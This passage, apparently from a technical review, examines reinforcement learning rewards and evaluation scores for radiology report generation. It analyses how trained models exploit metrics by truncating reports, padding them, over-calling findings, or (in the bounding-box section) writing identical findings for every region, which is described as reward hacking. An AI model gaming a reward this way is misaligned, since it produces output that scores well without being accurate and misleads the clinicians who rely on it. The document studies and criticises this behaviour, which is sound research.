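| BERTScore | 29.0 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 29.8 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |
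| RadGraph F1 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |

The RadGraph reward cut the average report to less than half its former length. CheXbert F1, which filler doesn't affect, fell from 49.0 to 34.1, so the model must have dropped more than filler. RadGraph F1 barely rose, and each of the other three rewards raised it more. Part of the reason is that the reward was the complete version of RadGraph F1, while the table gives the partial version, so training may have raised the rewarded score by more than the table shows.

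When RadCliQ was the reward, every score improved. Most of these gains are weak evidence of better reports, since RadCliQ is calculated from these or similar scores. GREEN, which was not used in training, rose from 29.1 to 32.7 while the reports became 17% shorter, so padding can't explain the gain. But GREEN matches radiologists' error counts only loosely on model-written reports, so a gain of 3.6 points doesn't establish that a radiologist would find fewer errors.

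Models trained with BERTScore or GLEU as the reward did about as well as the one trained with RadCliQ, and slightly better on GREEN and macro F1. Gundersen and colleagues suspect that the higher GREEN scores are partly due to longer reports. Length could explain the small lead over the RadCliQ model, but not the gain over the supervised model, whose reports were just as long.

The same team also applied the RadCliQ reward to Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that they had not first fine-tuned on X-ray reports. Its RadCliQ score improved from 1.67 to 1.05, better than the supervised RadVLM's 1.14. But it did worse than the supervised model on the other two scores, with a macro F1 of 22.3 compared with 30.5 and a GREEN score of 25.8 compared with 29.1.

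### Why RadGraph F1 might favour short reports

RadGraph F1 can reward omissions even though it includes recall, because it relies on exact matching. Suppose a model writes "Heart size is normal. Trace fluid at the left costophrenic angle. No pneumothorax." Against the example reference, the complete RadGraph F1 is 0.47, because nothing in the middle sentence matches the reference in both wording and relation. Deleting that sentence raises the score to 0.67, even though the sentence is true and is the only one about disease.

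The partial version gives credit for "left", so the same deletion raises its score only from 0.59 to 0.67. The complete version therefore gives a larger reward for leaving out findings that radiologists word in several different ways. These are mostly signs of disease, since radiologists describe normal findings in stock phrases. This explanation fits the drop in CheXbert F1, but the experiment didn't test it.

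### A milder result with RadGraph F1, and a good one with BLEU-4

Guo and colleagues also tried RadGraph F1 as a reward and saw no such damage. They started from a different model and measured label F1 with the CheXpert labeller instead of CheXbert, so their figures aren't directly comparable with RadVLM's.

| Reward | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CheXpert precision | CheXpert recall | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
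| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.118 | 0.277 | 0.526 | 0.431 | 0.474 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.123 | 0.281 | 0.529 | 0.440 | 0.480 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.143 | 0.293 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.506 |

Training with the RadGraph reward changed the scores little here, while training with BLEU-4 improved all of them, including RadGraph F1, which rose from 0.220 to 0.246. The team's jumble of keywords, which outscored a readable report on RadGraph F1, was therefore a warning about what could go wrong, and this training did not produce text like it.

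Several differences between the two experiments could explain why the RadGraph reward did so much more harm to RadVLM, including the version of the score. Gundersen and colleagues used the complete version, which rewards truncation most strongly in the example above. Guo and colleagues say theirs measures entities and relations, which could describe more than one version.

The weight of the KL penalty also differed. It was 0.01 for RadVLM and between 0.05 and 0.12 for REVA-PO, so REVA-PO had to stay much closer to the supervised model, whose reports were of normal length. When Guo and colleagues removed the penalty from their BLEU-4 training, the rewards of sampled reports dropped towards zero early on. The model they report for that run has a CheXpert F1 of 0.463, lower than before reinforcement learning.

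The starting models differed too. REVA-PO's prompt includes a list of abnormalities that a separate image classifier has detected, such as "Cardiomegaly, Lung Opacity", which should make the model less likely to leave them out. The team also excluded reference reports shorter than 30 tokens from reinforcement learning, so any generated report below that length was compared with a longer reference.

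Finally, REVA-PO regularly resets to the checkpoint with the best validation score. BLEU's brevity penalty lowers that score for truncated reports, so a model that had started to shorten its reports would probably lose those changes at the next reset. The two experiments differ in all of these ways, so we can't tell which one caused the different results.

Training on BLEU-4 raised CheXpert F1 from 0.474 to 0.506, but about two thirds of that gain came from varying the KL weight from one report to the next. With an ordinary fixed weight, F1 rose only to 0.484.

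### Why rewarding similar words can improve the findings

BLEU-4 works as a reward, which is surprising because BLEU tracks radiologists' error counts poorly. GLEU and BERTScore also raised label F1 for RadVLM, and preference pairs chosen with BERTScore raised it in Hein and colleagues' experiments.

A likely reason is that training compares reports that one model has written about the same image. After supervised fine-tuning, these reports tend to share a style, so differences in wording more often reflect differences in content. Suppose a group consists of an exact copy of the example reference and Candidates B, C and D. Their BLEU-2 scores are 1.00, 0.84, 0.60 and 0.78, which gives advantages of about 1.4, 0.2, −1.4 and −0.2. Training would make the correct report more likely and the normal template less likely, but it would still slightly favour the wrong-side report. The result is much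 worse if the correct report is a paraphrase like Candidate A, but a model that has learned one hospital's style will seldom write one.

Guo and colleagues measured how often the two kinds of score agree. They sampled four reports for each of 2,130 validation images and calculated advantages from BLEU-4 and from CheXpert F1. Before reinforcement learning, the two advantages had the same sign for 75.6% of the reports, so training on BLEU-4 would have pushed those reports in the same direction as training on CheXpert F1. The same report ranked highest on both scores for 61.9% of the images, compared with about 25% by chance.

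After training on BLEU-4, these figures rose to 80.5% and 78.2%. The team takes this as a sign that good wording and correct diagnosis had become closely linked. The rise could also mean that the four reports had become more alike. If all four are identical, both scores tie, and the calculation counts this as agreement. The two scores can also agree on a wrong report, because CheXpert F1 ignores the side, size and position of a finding.

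### Rewards based on disease labels

Guo and colleagues tried rewarding label F1 directly, which seems more sensible than hoping that BLEU will improve it, but training collapsed early every time. They blame the reward's high variance within each group of sampled reports. That explanation is incomplete, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the spread. The coarseness of the reward may matter more. A short list of labels allows only a few possible values, so one changed word can move a report from the bottom of its group to the top.

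Other teams have trained on label F1 without a collapse. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used CheXbert F1 as the main reward for their method, DEER. They sampled eight reports per image and used batches of 64, compared with four reports and batches of eight for REVA-PO. Larger groups and batches average out more of the noise, which may be why their training did not collapse.

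DEER makes two further changes to GRPO. The first reduces the number of images from which the model learns nothing because all the sampled reports earn the same reward. This happened for 35.5% of the groups of reports in the full training set. The team had the supervised model write ten reports for each image and favoured images whose reports differed in their labels. This reduced the share of such groups to 16.9% and let DEER train on a fifth of the data. The second change multiplies each token's advantage by a weight that is larger for words with more influence on CheXbert's output, such as "effusion", than for words like "there is".

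The team compared three ways of using the reward. In the two-phase version, the model trained first on label F1 alone, then on label F1 plus a quarter of the BLEU-2 score.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 0.441 | 0.386 | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| Label F1 only | 0.486 | 0.617 | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| Label F1 + BLEU-2 throughout | 0.481 | 0.615 | 0.510 | 0.081 |
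| Label F1, then label F1 + BLEU-2 | 0.493 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 0.097 |

Training on label F1 alone halved BLEU-4, as expected from a reward that ignores wording. The second phase restored BLEU-4 without lowering label F1. Lu and colleagues conclude that mixing the two rewards from the start makes the model less accurate in exchange for better style, but the difference in F1 is only 0.006 and could easily be chance.

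CheXbert supplies the reward, the token weights and the final score in these experiments, so the rise from 0.385 to 0.516 wasn't measured on a held-out metric. GREEN and RadGraph F1 are held out, and they vary widely among models with the same label F1. The version of the method trained on all the data also reached 0.516, but it scored 0.311 on GREEN and 0.289 on RadGraph F1, compared with 0.258 and 0.231 for DEER. Lu and colleagues attribute DEER's lower BLEU and ROUGE scores to training on fewer template phrases. This may also have lowered its GREEN score, because GREEN gives credit for normal findings, but the lower score could equally mean that DEER makes more errors that the labels don't cover.

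### Higher precision with more false findings

Precision and recall both rose in Lu and colleagues' experiment, which might suggest that the model invented less. But the trained model also asserted many more findings, so the number of false ones could still grow. For every 100 positive labels in the references, the number of false-positive labels is

100 × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

This is exact when precision and recall come from pooled counts. DEER's figures are averages over individual reports, so its results are approximate.

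| Model and reward | Precision | Recall | False positives per 100 reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVA-PO, before reinforcement learning | 0.526 | 0.431 | 39 |
| REVA-PO, BLEU-4 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 34 |
| DEER, before reinforcement learning | 0.441 | 0.386 | 49 |
| DEER, label F1 only | 0.486 | 0.617 | 65 |
| OraPO, fact-based label reward | 0.342 | 0.811 | 156 |

The BLEU-4 reward reduced false positives slightly, while the label reward increased them by about a third. This is expected from the break-even probabilities, since a model with a low F1 gains from asserting findings to which it assigns a low probability. DEER's supervised model also asserted fewer labels than the references contain, so some of the increase corrects its earlier under-reporting of disease.

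OraPO, the last model in the table, is a much clearer case of over-calling. Its reward splits a report into single statements, identifies the disease labels they support, and compares those labels with the reference's. In *Supplementary Material of OraPO*, Chen, Yu and colleagues report that the model found 81% of the positive labels after training on only 1,000 reports. But about two thirds of the positive labels it gave were wrong.

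The OraPO paper calls its method "deliberately recall-oriented" and argues that missing a common disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. MLRG, one of the two models with the best F1 in the paper's comparison, finds 47 of every 100 positive labels and adds 38 false ones. OraPO finds 34 more than MLRG but also adds about 118 more false ones, or three to four for each additional correct finding. Its F1 is still only slightly lower, at 0.481 compared with 0.505. A radiologist who had to check every finding might well prefer MLRG, although MLRG needed 240,000 training reports.

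These figures don't show how much of the over-calling came from the reward, since the starting model may already have over-called findings. An example from the supplement shows more directly what errors a label reward can fail to prevent. In the reference report, the patient has a consolidation in the right middle lobe, a small calcified granuloma (a harmless scar) in the left upper lobe, and no pleural effusions. OraPO's report describes nodules and pneumonia in both lungs, and pleural effusions that have decreased since an earlier study.

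Chen and colleagues count only the effusions as a false positive. The nodules match the lung lesion label and the pneumonia matches its own label, so both receive full credit, even though the reference has only one granuloma and disease in only one lung. Reporting nodules throughout both lungs instead of a single old scar could lead doctors to look for cancer.

### Mixed rewards and edited reports

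Combining several scores might prevent a model from exploiting the weakness of any one of them. In *EditGRPO*, Zhang, Malon and colleagues (2025) summed RadGraph F1, CheXbert micro F1 and RaTEScore with equal weights, leaving out GREEN because it takes too long to compute. A small test on IU-Xray supports including CheXbert micro F1. When the reward used only RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore, macro F1 fell from 5.3 to 3.6 on a scale of 100. Adding CheXbert micro F1 raised it to 6.1.

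On MIMIC-CXR, the same mixed reward had very different effects depending on the training method.

| Training | CheXbert F1, micro | CheXbert F1, macro | RadGraph F1 | RaTEScore | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.514 | 0.334 | 0.294 | 0.543 | 0.358 |
| GRPO only | 0.138 | 0.097 | 0.091 | 0.407 | 0.268 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 0.478 | 0.304 | 0.296 | 0.541 | 0.350 |
| Supervised, then Dr. GRPO | 0.547 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.546 | 0.363 |
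| Supervised, then EditGRPO | 0.559 | 0.367 | 0.284 | 0.571 | 0.383 |

Without a supervised stage, the model trained with GRPO often produced generic statements that nothing was abnormal. Most patients in such data have few abnormalities, so a model that can't yet read the images is likely to be mostly right if it reports normal findings. GREEN scores barely reflect this problem. The GRPO-only model scored 0.268 on GREEN, higher than the 0.225 of MedGemma, a medical model from Google in the same comparison, although MedGemma's micro F1 was more than three times as high.

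Qwen3-VL is also a general model, but it improved on every score when Gundersen and colleagues trained it with RadCliQ as the reward. This could be because it is larger and newer than the model in the EditGRPO experiments, or because the reward was different.

Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that removes two divisions. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives too much weight to images whose sampled reports score almost the same. It also divides by the length of the report, so each token of a long bad report is penalised less than each token of a short one. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can favour long and incorrect output. Some of the changes in length that researchers attribute to a score may therefore come from the algorithm.

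EditGRPO adds corrected reports to the group. The model writes five reports for an image, and a program edits a copy of each by comparing its entities with the reference's. The program applies the following rules:

1. If a sentence says that something is present and the reference says it is absent, or the reverse, the matching reference sentence replaces it.
2. If a sentence contains a finding that the reference lacks, a similar reference sentence replaces it. If there is no similar one, the program deletes the sentence.
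3. If the reference contains a finding that the report lacks, the program appends the reference sentence.

The program would delete "Bibasilar atelectasis" from Candidate D and replace Candidate C's denial of the effusion with "Small left pleural effusion". This solves a basic problem of GRPO, which can reinforce only what the model writes. The rules compare findings only by name and by whether they are present, so the program might not correct the wrong side in Candidate B if the vectors for "left" and "right" are similar enough.

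GREEN rose from 0.358 to 0.383, a small but real gain on held-out data. RadGraph F1 fell slightly despite being part of the reward, and fell further on the ReXGradient collection, from 0.329 to 0.299. The team's explanation is that supervised training favours the references' exact wording, which RadGraph F1 depends on. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may not fully match radiologists' judgement and that the reports still need human evaluation.

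The edits also carry over omissions from the reference report. If Candidate D's atelectasis were real but missing from the reference, the program would delete a correct finding and probably give the edited report a higher reward.

### Padding when GREEN chooses the preferred report

Hein and colleagues used GREEN to choose preference pairs rather than as a direct reward. They trained CheXagent, a chest X-ray model with 8 billion parameters, using DPO, KTO and three other methods. LC-DPO adds a term for the difference in length between the two reports in a pair. IPO trains towards a fixed preference gap between the two reports instead of an ever larger one. ORPO adds a penalty for the rejected report to ordinary supervised training.

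For each method, they tried several settings and kept the one with the best GREEN score on the validation set. The resulting reports were much longer than before, and most of the extra text was repetition. The team therefore defined a length-controlled score:

LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(words in candidate / words in reference, 1)

They then chose the settings again, this time by LC-GREEN. The table gives the average number of words per report. The radiologists' reports averaged 58.4.

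| Method | Settings chosen by GREEN | Settings chosen by LC-GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| LC-DPO | 111.5 | 53.5 |
| IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 |
| KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 |
| ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 |

Reports became 2.5 times as long after DPO with settings chosen by GREEN score. The preference pairs were the same in both columns, so most of the extra length came from how the settings were chosen. Training also contributed, because the preferred reports in the pairs were on average 7% longer than the rejected ones, and earlier research had found that DPO amplifies a small bias towards length.

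However, the size of that bias doesn't predict how much padding DPO adds. For CheXagent-2, a newer model, the preferred reports were 19% longer, but DPO lengthened its output only from 46.8 to 60.9 words. Hein and colleagues point out that CheXagent-2 had been writing shorter reports than radiologists do, so the extra words may have made up for that.

Dividing by length counters repetition. Repeating Candidate C in full could raise its GREEN score from 0.67 to 0.80, but its LC-GREEN score would fall from 0.67 to 0.44. However, the correction penalises longer accurate wording as well as padding. Candidate A is correct but has 15 words to the reference's 10, so its LC-GREEN score is 0.67, the same as for the wrong-side report and the normal template. The correction also does nothing about truncation, because the divisor never falls below 1.

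KTO produced the largest gain in GREEN on the MIMIC-CXR test set, 31.9%. Its reports were at most 1.28 times as long as before, so the run with the largest gain did not have the worst padding. The CheXbert column in the table below shows the average of four F1 scores on a 100-point scale.

| Model and training | GREEN | LC-GREEN | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 0.249 | 0.218 | 47.9 |
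| + KTO, reports labelled by GREEN | 0.328 | 0.293 | 51.7 |
| + KTO, reports labelled by BERTScore | 0.304 | 0.279 | 54.6 |
| CheXagent-2 | 0.326 | 0.297 | 55.1 |
| + DPO, reports labelled by GREEN | 0.387 | 0.339 | 56.4 |
| + DPO, reports labelled by BERTScore | 0.352 | 0.326 | 55.0 |

Length accounts for little of KTO's gain, since LC-GREEN rose by 34.1%. It accounts for more of DPO's gain. On reports from CheXpert Plus, which was not used in CheXagent's preference training, DPO raised GREEN by 29.9% but LC-GREEN by only 9.7%.

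CheXagent got higher held-out CheXbert scores when trained with BERTScore as the reward than with GREEN. This surprised Hein and colleagues, who suggest that GREEN is easier to over-optimise. For CheXagent-2, GREEN gave the higher scores, and training with BERTScore made the model worse at reporting some diseases. Its micro F1 over 14 labels rose from 57.8 to 59.7 because common labels, such as support devices and pleural effusion, improved, but its F1 fell from 0.284 to 0.066 for pneumonia and from 0.235 to 0.127 for consolidation. A hospital would probably not accept such a large loss in recognising pneumonia in exchange for better reporting of tubes and pacemakers.

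### Reports checked against the X-ray

Most of this evidence on invented findings is indirect. The precision figures for REVA-PO, DEER and OraPO may count real findings as false positives if the radiologist didn't mention them, and a GREEN score doesn't separate invented findings from other errors. The false effusion in OraPO's report is better evidence than most because the reference report explicitly states that there was no effusion, but it is only one example.

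Guo and colleagues print the reports their model generated for two patients at each stage of training. For one patient, the supervised model reported a tortuous aorta, atelectasis and mild congestion of the lung's blood vessels, none of which the reference report supports. After training on BLEU-4, the model no longer reported any of them. For the other patient, it corrected the side of a lung opacity. The team thanks a radiologist for help with the evaluation, but the printed comparison is with the reference reports. Two chosen cases also can't show how often such corrections occur.

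Hein and colleagues had a radiologist check 18 reports against the images, six for each of three X-rays, and mark correct and incorrect statements. The radiologist could also see the reference reports. On the first X-ray, CheXagent-2 missed small effusions on both sides, which the two preference-trained versions reported.

The second X-ray was normal, but the two reports from models trained with BERTScore each invented an abnormality at the right lung base. One described mild atelectasis and the other a faint opacity. The reports from the GREEN-trained models described no such abnormality, though one was padded, denying both pneumothorax and pleural effusion twice. These examples cover only three patients, so they illustrate the two problems but don't measure how common either is.

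The radiologist also marked statements that nobody could check without an earlier study. After training with GREEN, for example, CheXagent-2 described a heart as "enlarged but stable", although it had received no earlier image. Reference reports contain many such comparisons, so rewarding a model for matching those reports does little to discourage it from inventing comparisons.

A model can also score better without reading images any better. Hein and colleagues kept the image encoder fixed during preference training and changed only the language model. They tested CheXagent on six other X-ray tasks, such as identifying a disease or answering a question about the image. Average accuracy was 76.0% before training and between 75.4% and 76.2% afterwards, while CheXbert F1 for the reports rose by up to 14%. The training seems mainly to have changed what the model wrote about the features it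 could already extract.

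## Scores and rewards that check the image

None of the scores described so far would change if someone replaced the X-ray with another patient's. For a score to depend on the image, a program has to turn the image into something it can compare with text. An embedding model can map X-rays and reports to vectors in one shared space, with matching pairs close together. A report-writing model can draw a box around the part of the X-ray that each finding concerns, and a program can check the box. A separate model can also list findings from the X-ray without the radiologist's report.

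### VLScore's triangle

Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal (2024), in *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports*, use the shared space. Their embedding model, LIMITR, learned to find the report that belongs to a given X-ray and the reverse. It supplies a vector i for the image, r for the reference and g for the candidate, and the three points form a triangle with area T:

T = ½ √( |i − g|² × |i − r|² − ((i − g) · (i − r))² )

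VLScore = max(1 − T/C, 0)

The constant C is 890, the largest area in the ReXVal test set. A small triangle gives a score near 1.

A triangle's area is half its base times its height. If the base runs from the image to the reference, the height is the candidate's distance from the line through those two points. An exact copy of the reference has a height of zero and scores 1 whatever the X-ray shows, so VLScore does not penalise a candidate for copying the radiologist's mistake. The base also varies in length between patients, so a reference far from its image lowers the scores of all the candidates for that patient.

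On ReXVal, VLScore had a Kendall's tau of 0.718 with radiologists' error counts, compared with 0.515 for RadGraph F1. The cosine similarity of the two report vectors, which leaves out the image vector, reached 0.555. A measure that used only the angle at the image's corner of the triangle reached 0.678, so differences in the length of the base probably don't explain most of the gain. But all these values pool different patients, so they don't show how well VLScore ranks several drafts for one X-ray.

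The choice of embedding model matters as much as the image. Tau ranged from 0.526 with ConVIRT to 0.718 with LIMITR, which the same three researchers built. *CAG-VLM* (2025) applies VLScore to X-rays of the heart's arteries with three other embedding models. Scores from different models are not comparable.

Dawidowicz and colleagues also created 979 altered reports by editing the reports of 440 MIMIC-CXR studies by hand. The table shows the average score of each kind of altered report against the original.

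| Change to the report | Number | BLEU-4 | RadGraph F1 | VLScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative word replaced | 133 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Location changed | 187 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Severity changed | 95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Irrelevant sentence removed | 119 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Sentence about the abnormality removed | 238 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Normal report replaced with a standard normal report | 207 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.85 |

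The location changes include swaps of left and right, as in Candidate B (wrong side). BLEU-4 drops about as much for a location change as for a missing "the", while VLScore drops about three times as much for the location change. The last row covers patients with normal X-rays, so a high score is correct there. The comparison doesn't show how much the image contributed, because LIMITR's text vectors might have separated the reports on their own.

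### Findings estimated from the X-ray

VLScore needs a reference, which doesn't exist yet when a model drafts a report for a new patient. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, do without one. Their score works in three steps:

1. A vision-language model, MedGemma-27B, answers two opposite questions about each of 69 findings: whether it is present and whether the chest is free of it. The average of the "yes" probability for the first and the "no" probability for the second is the belief I. A model that says yes to everything ends up near ½.
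2. Another model, RadVLM-7B, writes five descriptions of the X-ray. The share of them that mention the finding sets a minimum for I.
3. A language model marks each finding as asserted, denied or unmentioned in the candidate.

An asserted finding then scores I − 0.75, a denied one scores 0.25 − I, and an unmentioned one scores 0. RadRef weights these scores by confidence and by relevance to the reason for the study, then divides the total by the highest total possible for that X-ray.

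Asserting a finding therefore scores better than omitting it only if the belief that it is present is above 0.75. This threshold is well above the break-even points of the text-based scores, so RadRef gives much less reason to guess.

Suppose the image model's beliefs for the example X-ray are 0.90 for effusion, 0.10 for atelectasis, and 0.05 each for an enlarged heart and a pneumothorax. The values in the table are calculated without the weights. In the second column, the image model wrongly puts atelectasis at 0.80. In the third, a normal X-ray replaces the example, and the belief in an effusion is 0.05.

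| Candidate | Own X-ray | Own X-ray, image model wrong about atelectasis | Another patient's normal X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct paraphrase) | 0.79 | 0.92 | −0.40 |
| B (wrong side) | 0.79 | 0.92 | −0.40 |
| C (normal template) | −0.36 | −0.42 | 0.80 |
| D (invented finding) | −0.14 | 1.00 | −1.27 |

RadRef ignores side, severity and change over time, so candidates A and B tie. It gives the normal template the lowest score on the example X-ray, but one wrong belief is enough to rank the candidate with the invented finding first.

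### Agreement with radiologists

Schwartz and colleagues compared RadRef with other scores on ReXVal, using only pairs of candidate reports for the same X-ray. They counted only false and missed findings as errors. For each score, the percentages below exclude pairs in which both reports received the same value.

| Score | Pairs ranked as radiologists did | Within-study tau |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 76.9% | 0.480 |
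| GREEN | 73.9% | 0.399 |
| RadRef | 73.1% | 0.353 |
| RadFact | 72.6% | 0.358 |
| RadGraph F1 | 65.3% | 0.284 |
| CheXbert F1 | 59.3% | 0.152 |
| ROUGE-L | 50.2% | 0.004 |
| BLEU-4 | 45.1% | −0.093 |

ROUGE-L's pooled tau on ReXVal was 0.56, but nearly all of that apparent agreement came from comparing different patients. RadRef does about as well as GREEN without needing a reference report, although it gave equal scores to 38% of the pairs. Its agreement is 64.3% when those ties get half credit.

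A second test measures image fidelity more directly, because its two radiologists could see the X-ray. They separately marked the false and missed findings in 100 reports written by MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad. For false findings, Schwartz and colleagues used a variant of RadRef that counts assertions with a belief below 0.25. It agreed with one radiologist's ranking on 53.4% of pairs and with the other's on 61.7%, where chance is 50%. CRIMSON, which uses the reference instead of the image, reached 75.8% and 76.0%.

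On this evidence, the radiologist's report is more reliable than MedGemma-27B's reading of the X-ray for identifying what the X-ray doesn't show. RadRef (64.1% and 53.0%) and CRIMSON (63.1% and 49.2%) were about equal on missed findings. The two readers often disagreed with each other, so small differences mean little, but CRIMSON's lead on false findings is large.

RadRef also gave 23.4% of radiologists' own reports a score below zero, which is lower than an empty report would score. No radiologist has reviewed these cases. Some of the reports may contain mistakes, but the share of negative scores differed by 15.4 percentage points between two image models, so many of the low scores probably come from the image model's errors.

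### When the image model shares the generator's habits

RadRef's accuracy is limited by the model that supplies its beliefs. Agreement on ReXVal was 73.1% with MedGemma-27B and 68.6% with Lingshu-32B, another medical model, but 43.3% with the smaller MedGemma-4B, which is below chance. When a candidate asserted a finding that the reference denied, MedGemma-4B's average belief in that finding was 0.746, compared with 0.302 for MedGemma-27B. A reward based on MedGemma-4B's beliefs would therefore encourage many of the false findings that the score should penalise.

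RadRef's second step carries a similar risk. RadVLM-7B probably learned some of the same correlations from its training reports as other generators did. If such a correlation leads it to mention atelectasis in four of its five descriptions, the belief becomes at least 0.80, even if MedGemma-27B's answers put it at 0.10. A generator that learned the same correlation would then earn credit for mentioning atelectasis. Schwartz and colleagues did not train a report generator on RadRef, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

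Giving the image model the report too would make it rely less on the image. *ModaLens* (2026) describes a test in which MedGemma-27B answered questions about 3,199 X-rays before and after researchers swapped the image, usually for another X-ray of the same patient. The answer changed in 20.94% of trials without the report and in only 4.26% with it. RadRef avoids this problem because MedGemma-27B never receives the candidate report.

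### Rewards for drawing the right box

Bounding boxes provide a way to check a model's output without relying on a second model's assessment of the disease. Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to examine the X-ray region by region before writing its report. For each region, such as the left lung, the model gives the region's name, the corners of a box and a short description. The correct boxes and descriptions come from Chest ImaGenome, which links phrases in MIMIC-CXR reports to regions of the image.

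The spatial reward measures intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is the average over all the regions in the reference, and a missing region counts as 0. The factual reward is the RadGraph F1 between the model's description of a region and the reference's. A region earns it only if its box is good enough:

reward = spatial reward + (factual reward, if IoU > 0.25)

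A correctly sized box shifted sideways by half its width has an IoU of 0.33, so this threshold is lenient. Anatomy is also in much the same place in most chest X-rays, so a model might pass by drawing the same average boxes for every patient. Those boxes would be a useful control, as the normal template is for reports.

The team tested the parts of the reward with a quarter of the training data. All the scores are on a 100-point scale.

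| Reward for the region-by-region step | RadGraph F1 | BLEU-4 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.18 | 5.36 | 55.22 |
| Spatial only | 20.68 | 6.63 | 52.30 |
| Factual only | 20.27 | 4.69 | 54.27 |
| Both, IoU threshold 0.25 | 23.73 | 7.89 | 55.25 |
| Both, IoU threshold 0.5 | 20.21 | 4.98 | 54.74 |

With the spatial reward alone, the model located regions correctly but wrote the same findings for different regions, which Musinguzi and colleagues call reward hacking. With the factual reward alone, the model could earn credit for a description attached to the wrong part of the image, and it did worse on all three scores than with neither reward. They argue that a threshold of 0.5 also failed because too few boxes passed it early in training.

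The paper gives no error margins for these comparisons, so a benefit that appears only at a threshold of 0.25 could partly be luck. Its results for a threshold of 0 are also identical to those for the factual reward alone on all five scores. A threshold of 0 should still include the spatial reward, so the two rows may come from a single run.

In a separate comparison, rewarding only the final report gave a RadGraph F1 of 21.0, rewarding only the region-by-region step gave 23.2, and rewarding both gave 27.9. RadGraph F1 is part of the reward, and every score in the evaluation compares text with the reference. The factual reward also compares text with the reference, since its region descriptions come from the radiologist's report. The gains therefore show closer agreement with the reference, but not necessarily with the image.

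### Good boxes and worse reports

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, let the model look again at each region it selects. When their system, ARIVE, writes a box, a program crops that part of the X-ray and feeds it back to the model, which then continues its reasoning. Reinforcement learning combines four rewards with equal weight:

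- the IoU of the boxes, minus 0.05 for each box beyond the number in the reference
- the CheXbert F1 of the reasoning
- the CheXbert F1 of the final report
- the average of the simple, partial and complete RadGraph F1 of the final report

The first three rewards give more weight to rare regions and findings. The team removed each reward in turn and tested the results on MIMIC-ABN, a set of abnormal X-rays. IoU comes from the 142 cases with hand-checked boxes, and CheXbert F1 is the micro average over 14 labels.

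| Training | Mean IoU | Report F1, 142 cases | Report F1, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.514 |
| All four rewards | 0.474 | 0.505 | 0.545 |
| Without the box reward | 0.455 | 0.492 | 0.539 |
| Without the reasoning label reward | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.539 |
| Without the report label reward | 0.493 | 0.463 | 0.526 |
| Without the RadGraph reward | 0.477 | 0.485 | 0.542 |

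Of all the reinforcement learning runs, the one without the report label reward had the best boxes but the worst reports. On the full test set, training with all four rewards raised F1 by 0.031, and removing the box reward lowered it by only 0.006, so most of the gain came from rewards that compare text.

A correct box doesn't mean the sentence is true, because the boxes mark anatomy, not disease. The box around the left lung base is the same whether or not there is fluid. In one case that Huang and colleagues print, ARIVE outlined the heart, described it as mildly enlarged and repeated this in the report, although the reference mentions no enlargement. The box did make the claim easier to check. With the boxes and reasoning, a radiologist found errors in 11 of 100 reports, compared with 8 without them, but the median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. This second review covered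 the same reports two weeks later, so familiarity may have helped.

The same radiologist graded reports from 1 to 5 with the X-ray in view. ARIVE averaged 3.47 and the general model Qwen3.5 averaged 3.51, although Qwen3.5 made 216 observations that the reference reports lacked and ARIVE made 66. Huang and colleagues suggest that the radiologist accepted some of these extra observations as true. If so, rewards based on the reference reports had trained ARIVE to leave out some real findings as well as invented ones.

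Suitable boxes are also scarce. Both teams relied on Chest ImaGenome, which covers only chest X-rays, and a program drew most of its boxes. The upper and middle lung zones and the tops of the lungs account for about 2.8% of the boxes in ARIVE's training data. A small pneumothorax often shows at the top of the lung, so the reward has few examples from an area where a missed finding can be urgent.

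### Swapping, blanking and erasing

A direct way to test a score is to keep the report and the reference, replace the X-ray with another patient's, and measure how far the score falls. In the RadRef example, Candidate A's score falls from 0.79 to −0.40 when the X-ray is replaced with a normal one, but the normal template's score rises from −0.36 to 0.80. The test should therefore start from correct reports and use X-rays with different findings, because the same report can be correct for two normal patients.

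Schwartz and colleagues ran a version of this test on ReXVal with 20 random re-pairings. RadRef's agreement with radiologists on the correct X-rays was 4.1 standard deviations above its average on the swapped ones. With Lingshu-32B as the image model, the difference was 2.5 standard deviations. The score depends on the image, though a model that consistently misreads X-rays could pass the same test.

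To test whether a report generator uses the image, one can give it the wrong X-ray and score the new report against the original reference. If the generator ignores the image, its score will not drop, and the scores of Babar and colleagues' older models dropped very little in their shuffling test. Newer generators can also make poor use of the image. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues connected two language models directly to a CT image encoder, and the models reported 1.51 and 1.97 abnormal findings per scan, while the references had 3.43.

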